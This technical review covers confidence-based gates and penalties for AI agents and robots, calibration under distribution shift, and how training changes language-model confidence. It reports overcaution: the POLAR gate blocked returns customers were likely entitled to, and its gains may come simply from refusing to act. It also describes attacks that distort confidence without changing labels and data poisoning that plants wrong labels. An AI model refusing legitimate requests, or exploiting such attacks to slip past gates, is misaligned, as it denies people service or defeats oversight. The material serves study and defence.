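SURE-Act raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's score by 0.034 on complete tasks similar to its training data. It scored about 0.15 higher than two rules adapted from uncertainty-based systems. Those rules stepped in at every decision, mostly to ask questions, while SURE-Act stepped in at 19% of decisions and handed control back after repeating the same choice three times. Without that stopping rule, SURE-Act stepped in at 93% of decisions and lowered the agent's score by 0.071, so much of its lead over the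 two rules may come from interrupting less often.

SURE-Act also increased critical errors by 2.2 percentage points on the familiar kinds of task, whereas the rules that lowered the agent's score reduced these errors. SURE-Act's formula treats predicted harm as a penalty, which a large enough expected gain in success can outweigh.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a gate instead. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how to undo the change. An exact reversal scores close to 1, and an action with no way back scores 0. For a partial remedy, such as a cancellation with a fee, the score is

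reversibility = confidence in the written rule × (1 − loss)

A confidence of 0.9, which is not the agent's own, and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.81. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and the gate blocks anything that scores below 0.80, however confident the agent is.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the same three kinds of customer service that Bouchard and Chauhan used, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and service. POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. For Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the reward rose from 0.35 to 0.46, compared with 0.39 when a language model judged each action instead. For Qwen3.5-27B on retail tasks, it fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges there, though customers may have been entitled to them.

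The gains may come just from refusing to act. In a separate set of airline tests, a version that blocked almost every change raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues didn't label the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

They suggest checking reversibility only when the agent seems uncertain, which would block fewer legitimate requests. The agent in the disk-space example was 97% confident, so it could then delete the accounts without any check.

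## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs and under attack

The agent in the disk-space example was confident because it lacked a piece of information. A model can also be confident because an input is unlike anything in its training data, or because someone has tampered with the input. Weights, penalties and gates all depend on the model being more uncertain where it is wrong, which is least likely in these conditions.

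### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Suppose a classifier tells people from bins by height alone. It has learned from bins about 1 metre tall and people about 1.7 metres tall, and its score for "person" exceeds its score for "bin" by

gap = 10 × (height in metres − 1.35)

With two classes, the softmax function turns this gap into a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−gap)).

| Object | Height (m) | Gap | Probability of "person" |
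|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 1.0 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Person | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Lamp post | 3.0 | 16.5 | 0.9999999 |

The classifier is more confident that the lamp post is a person than that a typical person is one, because its confidence depends only on distance from the dividing line at 1.35 metres.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that most common image networks can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data. These networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and each class score is a straight-line function of the input within a region. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between one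 class's score and the others grows at a steady rate, so that class's probability approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in the final region.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem because it only divides every score by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the person's probability to 0.85 and the lamp post's to 0.9997. A stricter gate doesn't help either, since any threshold that blocks the lamp post also blocks the typical person. An ensemble fails too if all its members have learned "taller means person". Hein and colleagues show that an older design, the radial basis function network, avoids the problem. It scores an input by its closeness to the training examples, so the probabilities even out when an input is far from all of them.

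The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and no image can be arbitrarily far from the others. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network on several kinds of image. They also trained a second version to assign equal probability to every class on random noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise as well |
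|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photos | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The extra training worked very well on noise and images of house numbers, and it didn't raise the error rate on the original task. But it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photos resemble the training images but show different things. A robot's camera is more likely to produce that kind of unfamiliar image than random noise.

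### Calibration as conditions change

Inputs often drift away from the training data gradually, as when fog sets in or a lens gets dirty. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) imitated this by applying 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, making 80 versions of each test set. The table gives the median calibration error across these versions and the error that a quarter of them exceeded. ImageNet is a collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

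| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | above 0.288 | 0.102 | above 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | above 0.180 | 0.072 | above 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | above 0.174 | 0.043 | above 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | above 0.110 | 0.032 | above 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling fits its one number to familiar data, and that number may not suit other data. On advertising data with scrambled categories, its median error was higher than with no correction (0.113 against 0.097).

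Ensembles coped best with strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Their advantage doesn't seem to come from their size, because a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on the DNA of ten groups of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar groups. Among the predictions that a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let through, every method, including ensembles, was right less than 65% of the time.

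### How training changes a language model's confidence

Training can damage a language model's calibration as much as unfamiliar inputs can. Developers train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sure answer, and a confident wrong answer gets no extra penalty.

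In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They prove that, if nothing in training preserves variety, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one complete solution. That certainty can carry over to similar problems where the solution is wrong.

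Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for badly stated confidence:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and -0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of p. Choosing an answer more likely to be right therefore always increases the model's average reward.

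Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the average reward for honestly stating confidence p is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is −0.19 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0, so a model that is 50% confident in its answer could get a higher average reward by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

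| Training | Similar: accuracy | Similar: AUROC | Similar: calibration error | Other: accuracy | Other: AUROC | Other: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors. Its AUROC was 0.50 and its calibration error equalled its error rate, the same figures a model would get by always stating 100%. The comparison is a little unfair, because this version had never practised stating its confidence. But separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained to predict when the model was right reached an AUROC of only 0.60 at best on the other sets. The confidence penalty helped on both familiar and unfamiliar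 questions, although the calibration error was still seven times as large on the unfamiliar ones.

Ma and colleagues found that this combined reward lowered accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with ordinary training. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. An overconfident model's more confident answers are also more often right, so training for accuracy raises its confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it. Their method, DCPO, rewards the working and the stated confidence separately. It also bases part of the confidence target on several attempts at the same problem. If five of eight attempts are right, that part of the target is 0.625, which is less noisy than the 0 or 1 from a single attempt. Across five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training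 to 0.128.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that calibration training before reinforcement learning improved both the accuracy and the calibration of every confidence-aware method it tested. *CALIBER* (2026) trains two separate estimates, one before reasoning of whether the model can solve the question and one afterwards of whether its answer is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes rewards that deliberately favour underconfidence or overconfidence. Underconfidence would suit a gate whose fallback does much less harm than a wrong action.

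Researchers disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that the advantage is greater in larger models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds the same benefit from reasoning on tasks that need it, but less consistent gains on factual questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer.

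These findings are compatible because calibration error falls when accuracy rises towards confidence that was already high. In the table above, ordinary training reduced the error on similar questions, where accuracy rose by 23 points, and increased it on the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed.

### What newer models get right and wrong

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so some extra reasoning helped but more of it didn't. The Brier score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right, which may explain part of the gain. A newer model isn't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models and nearly twice the score for guessing at random and stating 25%. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per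 question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models.

A gate lets through only the most confident answers, so calibration error at high confidence matters more than the average error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, while o3-mini and several other older models exceeded 0.4. At the highest level of stated confidence, the errors were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A gate would therefore perform quite differently with these three models, even though their average errors are nearly the same.

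A model can also fail to act on its own uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that often had no good answer, for example because they rested on a false premise. Reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often answer unsolvable problems even though their internal signals distinguish these from solvable ones.

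A model's cautious wording can't replace a measured confidence signal. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a Llama and a Qwen model with versions trained on worked reasoning. The trained versions expressed more hesitation and corrected themselves more, but their internal confidence wasn't correspondingly lower. A gate triggered by hesitant phrases would mostly have detected a change in style.

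### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Many attacks on image classifiers make small changes to a picture so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can instead leave every label unchanged and alter only the confidence, lowering it for correct predictions and raising it for wrong ones.

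Under one such attack, a standard ImageNet network kept its accuracy of 76.01%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. But Galil and El-Yaniv found that the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible threshold, rose from 7.0% to 45.7%. Accepting predictions at random would have given an error rate of 24%, so the gate was worse than having no confidence estimate.

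The attack also raised the error rate of a classifier with a built-in option to decline, from 0.67% to about 8% on the images it accepted. An ensemble of five networks was more resistant than a single network, but its average error rose from 6.4% to between 29% and 38%. Larger ensembles were more resistant still. Standard adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, helped little.

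To distort confidence this way on a large scale, an attacker needs to know or guess well which predictions are right. But some attackers wouldn't care which are right. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, a lender approves loans when its model is confident enough. Someone who wanted to ruin the lender could try to raise the confidence of every approval, whether or not the applicant would repay.

An attacker may also want to make a model's confidence too low. In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), a classifier still labels an altered photo of a Samoyed dog correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence, so almost any gate would block the prediction. The paper proposes adding such images to the training data as a defence.

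Similar attacks work on other kinds of models. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends them to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that attacks can seriously distort the confidence language models state, and that most of the countermeasures tested were ineffective or made the problem worse.

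Some defences for images look more promising. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains a model that matches images with text to keep its uncertainty calibrated under attack. In a strong test, the model had the highest accuracy and a lower calibration error than earlier defences. *CalCErt* (2026) requires no retraining. It calculates how badly calibrated a medical image classifier could become, at each level of confidence, if an attacker changes images by no more than a set amount. This bound is useful because a classifier can keep giving the right label under attack while its confidence becomes meaningless. The bound doesn't cover larger changes, such as those from a different scanner.

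### Planted training data

An attacker can also interfere during training. Pseudo-labelling is especially vulnerable because developers often collect unlabelled images from the internet without checking them, and confirmation bias can then reinforce a wrong label.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested attacks that plant images in the unlabelled training data to try to make a model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. Across three training methods and three datasets, the attacks succeeded 67% of the time when these images made up 0.1% of that data (about 50 images on CIFAR-10) and 91% of the time at 0.5%. The models remained as accurate as before on ordinary test images, so a normal test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

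FixMatch's threshold of 0.95 didn't prevent this, because the planted images make the model confident in the wrong label. Graded weights would have the same weakness.

More accurate methods were easier to attack. With 0.1% planted data on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch and five of eight against MixMatch, an earlier method. Attacks rarely worked on four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini suggests that better methods learn more from unlabelled images, including planted ones. More real labels protected some methods but not others. Increasing the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced the success rate against MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but the rate against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

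Carlini also found a defence based on how predictions change during training. The label of an ordinary image depends on many other images, whereas planted images mostly influence one another. In tests where the attack had worked, the defence found every planted image and flagged no ordinary ones. Where the attack had failed, it still found every planted image but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The developer has to train the model twice, once to find the planted images and once without them. Carlini expects future attacks to get around the defence.

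### One bad estimate, three failures

Such errors affect each of the delivery robot's uses of confidence. Suppose the shape by the kerb is a person, but the image is so unfamiliar, or so cleverly altered, that all five networks output a probability of 0.02 for a person, with a standard deviation of zero. If the robot saves the picture with the wrong label "bin", the label gets full weight in training. The uncertainty penalty on the straight route disappears, and the route's value rises to 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.6. The confidence that the way is clear is 0.98, which passes the gate's threshold of 0.9.

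| Use | Confidence too high | Confidence too low |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A wrong label counts fully in training | A useful example hardly counts |
| Penalty | A risky route looks safe | The robot takes needless detours |
| Gate | A dangerous action goes through | The robot stops although the way is clear |

An engineer might combine a penalty and a gate so that one can catch what the other misses. If both get their confidence estimates from the same five networks, a falsely high estimate can make both fail. A gate based on a separate sensor, such as a laser that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, could still stop the robot.

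Falsely low confidence can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. An attacker who can lower a robot's confidence can make it stop in the middle of a road, or make it request help so often that operators miss real emergencies. Giving too much weight to a mislabeled training example has the longest-lasting effects, because the network carries what it learned from the wrong label into later decisions.

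### Checks before relying on confidence

Developers of language models rarely publish the calibration results an engineer would need. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgement for each example, which most benchmarks can already provide.

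The test set should include shifted data, meaning conditions the system is likely to meet but didn't train on, such as rain, a new camera or a different group of customers. The most useful figure for a gate is the error rate among the actions it lets through, measured separately for each condition. A small test can't show that this rate is very low. If 1% of accepted actions were wrong, a sample of 300 accepted actions would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Where someone could profit from misleading the system, the tests should also include deliberately altered inputs, and the developer should check the system's confidence on them as well as its accuracy.

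The developer should compare a method that uses confidence with one that is equally cautious but ignores it. An uncertainty penalty should beat a constant penalty, and the developer should try several constants, because a badly chosen one is easy to beat. A gate that blocks uncertain actions should beat one that blocks the same share of actions at random. For confidence weights, the developer can compare against the same weights shuffled among the training examples, which keeps the overall amount of down-weighting but removes the information about which examples are uncertain.

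*The developer should also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.* AUROC measures this, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee it. But AUROC can be misleading when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy tasks right and states 0.9 confidence in all of them, then gets 50 of 100 hard tasks right and states 0.6 in all of those. Its AUROC over the whole test is 0.78, which looks respectable. Among the hard tasks alone it is 0.5, because the confidence scores don't separate the 50 right answers from the 50 wrong ones. The developer should therefore measure AUROC within each kind of task as well.
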